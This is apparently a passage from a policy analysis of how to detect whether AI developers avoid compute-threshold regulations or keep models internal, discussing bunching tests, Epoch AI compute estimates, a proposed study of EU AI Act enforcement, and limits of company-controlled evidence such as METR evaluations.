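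The numbers in this example are invented.

| Training computation as a multiple of the threshold | Expected models | Observed models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.63–0.79 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.79–1.00 | 10 | 18 |
| 1.00–1.26 | 10 | 4 |
| 1.26–1.58 | 10 | 8 |
| 1.58–2.00 | 10 | 10 |

There are eight more models than expected just below the threshold and eight fewer above it, which suggests that developers trained eight models slightly less to avoid the law. An excess below the threshold with no matching shortfall above it would suggest another cause, such as the popularity of a certain model size. If models fell into bins independently, a bin expected to contain ten would contain 18 or more only about 1.4% of the time. If only two models were expected per bin, the same proportional excess would not be unusual.

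The test would detect only developers who stay close to the threshold. A developer who distilled a large model into a much smaller one could end up far below it, where no cluster would be visible.

Public data aren't good enough for a bunching test at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Epoch AI identified 33 models above the threshold, the newest from mid-2025, before the AI Act's duties for such models began. Only 25 have a numerical estimate. Six of those are no more than 20% above the threshold, which doesn't look like avoidance, but their developers had little reason to avoid it yet. Epoch AI also found 22 models that were probably below the threshold but could have been above it, and a bunching test requires knowing which side such models are on.

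The estimates are least useful near the threshold. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI infers a model's training computation from its benchmark scores. It tested this method on models with known figures, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which put it on the wrong side of the threshold. The estimates also depend on judgement. One calculation put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4 × 10^24, but Epoch AI listed it at 10^25 because it outperformed its predecessor, which had used that much.

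Errors of this size would hide bunching even if it were common. In Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the most confident estimates have a 90% confidence interval that extends a factor of three in each direction. Suppose a developer deliberately stops at 9 × 10^24 operations. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the estimate has only about a 13% chance of falling between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25, and a 44% chance of exceeding the 10^25 threshold. Developers' own figures can be much more accurate, but few developers report them.

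There are even fewer data at 10^26, the threshold in California and New York. Epoch AI's list has two models above it, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and the estimate for Opus 4 is speculative. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. Even 80 might be too few to measure displacement, because many would be far above the threshold. Epoch AI's data also leave out undisclosed models, and many known models have no figure for training computation. In 2023, for example, 44 of 70 notable base models had one.

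The test needs figures from both sides of the threshold. A regulator could require exact figures from developers above it and might notice a shortage of models there. But developers that stay below it wouldn't have to report, so the excess of models there wouldn't appear in the regulator's data.

### A study of EU enforcement

A change in the law on a known date offers a more direct test. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so researchers could still commit to their methods before seeing any results. But the law changes little for large developers, who already have nearly the same duties in California. It also takes effect one day after the White House accord's deadline for hiring outside auditors, so the effects of the two could be hard to separate.

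The EU's enforcement powers, which began on 2 August 2026, are a better subject to study. The possible fines are large, and a company might avoid many duties by keeping a model internal. Although enforcement powers are already in effect, researchers could still publish which outcomes they will measure and what they will exclude before collecting the data.

Within each company that sells models in the EU, the study would compare models trained with more than 10^25 operations, which face the strictest duties, with smaller models, which face lighter ones. Anything that affects all of a company's models equally, such as a shortage of chips, would cancel out. The comparison is imperfect because a company may distil its small models from its large ones, so a delay to one could delay the other, and it may extend new safety procedures to both.

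The main outcome would be the number of days from a model's first use by most staff to its first public release anywhere. Researchers would record the EU release date separately, so that they didn't mistake a product withheld from Europe for one kept entirely internal. They would also record how much computing power staff used, and whether each model was tested for dangerous capabilities before most staff could use it.

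Studies of displacement should measure the amount of computing used internally as well as its share of the total. Suppose staff use 30 units of computing and customers use 70. If a delayed release cuts customers' use to 60, the internal share rises from 30% to 33%, which would look like displacement even though staff use no more than before.

The earlier period would start in August 2025, when the Act's duties began, so the study would measure the effect of enforcement and not of the whole Act. The later period would run until August 2027. Companies could have rushed to release models before enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol came out 24 days before then. The main analysis could therefore leave out models released within two months before or after that date. This would also exclude Fable 5, whose 105-day delay could dominate an average of only a few models.

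Before looking at the later period, researchers would check whether delays for large and small models had been changing in parallel. Each company might have only a few large models in the earlier period, so the check could easily miss a difference in trends.

Suppose the average delay then rises from 30 to 55 days for large models and from 20 to 25 days for small ones. The increase is 25 days for large models and 5 for small ones, so enforcement appears to have added 20 days. A longer delay alone doesn't show that work moved inside the company, so the other two outcomes matter too.

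| Delay for large models, relative to small ones | Staff computing, relative to its earlier trend | Internal models tested before wide use | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | Higher | No more than before | Displacement |
| Longer | No higher | No more than before | Slower release without displacement |
| Unchanged | No higher | More than before | Diffusion of benefits |
| Longer | Higher | More than before | Both displacement and diffusion |
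| Unchanged | No higher | No more than before | Neither |

The Hugging Face break-in is the most serious complication because it became public 17 days before enforcement began. It gave companies a reason to be more careful with their strongest models, which the EU rules also cover most strictly, so extra testing of internal models would be weak evidence of diffusion. Increased use of internal models would be somewhat more convincing evidence of displacement, because a company worried by a break-in has little reason to use them more. However, staff computing has no comparison group, and better models could raise it above its earlier trend without any change in the law.

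Anthropic's pause on new releases would also lengthen its delays, so researchers should report the results with and without Anthropic.

The number of companies limits what the study could show. Each company would contribute one result, the change in delay for its large models minus the change for its small ones. If enforcement had no effect, each result would be about equally likely to be positive or negative. With five companies, all five would then be positive about 3% of the time, and at least four would be positive about 19% of the time. One company's result could therefore determine whether the finding looked convincing. Rivals also watch each other's launches, so the five results wouldn't be fully independent.

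New York's law would be a useful check on the method. Because the law adds so little, the same analysis around 1 January 2027 should show almost no effect. A large apparent effect would mean the method was measuring something else, perhaps the effect of the White House accord.

### Evidence that companies control

Most of the dates and computing totals this study needs are known only to the companies. For its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic provided, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also had ten business days to test the model. It drafted the published summary, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it.

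METR had more access for its assessment of AI acceleration, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information. But METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can tell roughly what is missing, but they can't check whether the missing evidence supports METR's conclusions.

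A public summary can be accurate and still mislead. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but still thought a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. A company could likewise say truthfully that its internal use of AI hadn't doubled when it had risen by 97%.

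Researchers could ask for less sensitive information. METR (2025) planned to combine confidential assessments of individual companies into public assessments of the whole industry. The same approach would work here, because the test across five companies depends only on whether each company's result is positive or negative. METR could collect the dates privately and publish only the total, such as four out of five. This would tell rivals very little, though the public would have to trust METR's calculations and the companies' records. Companies could also refuse to take part, whereas the EU's AI Office can fine a company that refuses its information requests.

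First use also needs to be defined carefully. If the count starts when half of a company's staff can use a model, the company could give it to 45% of them, including every AI researcher, without starting the count. Recording when the first ten, the first hundred and half of all employees got access would make such early use harder to hide.

Whistleblowers could expose false records. California protects certain employees who report problems, but New York's law had no such protection when Kwon and Casper reviewed it in January 2026. An employee could reveal that a team had been using a model for months before its official start date, but probably couldn't supply comparable figures for every model, let alone for other companies.

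Developers send California summaries of internal risk, and will send them to New York, but these summaries need not include the dates and computing totals that would reveal displacement. New York's new office could ask for this information under its power to write further reporting rules, but it would also need to ask for past records to have comparable figures from before the law took effect.
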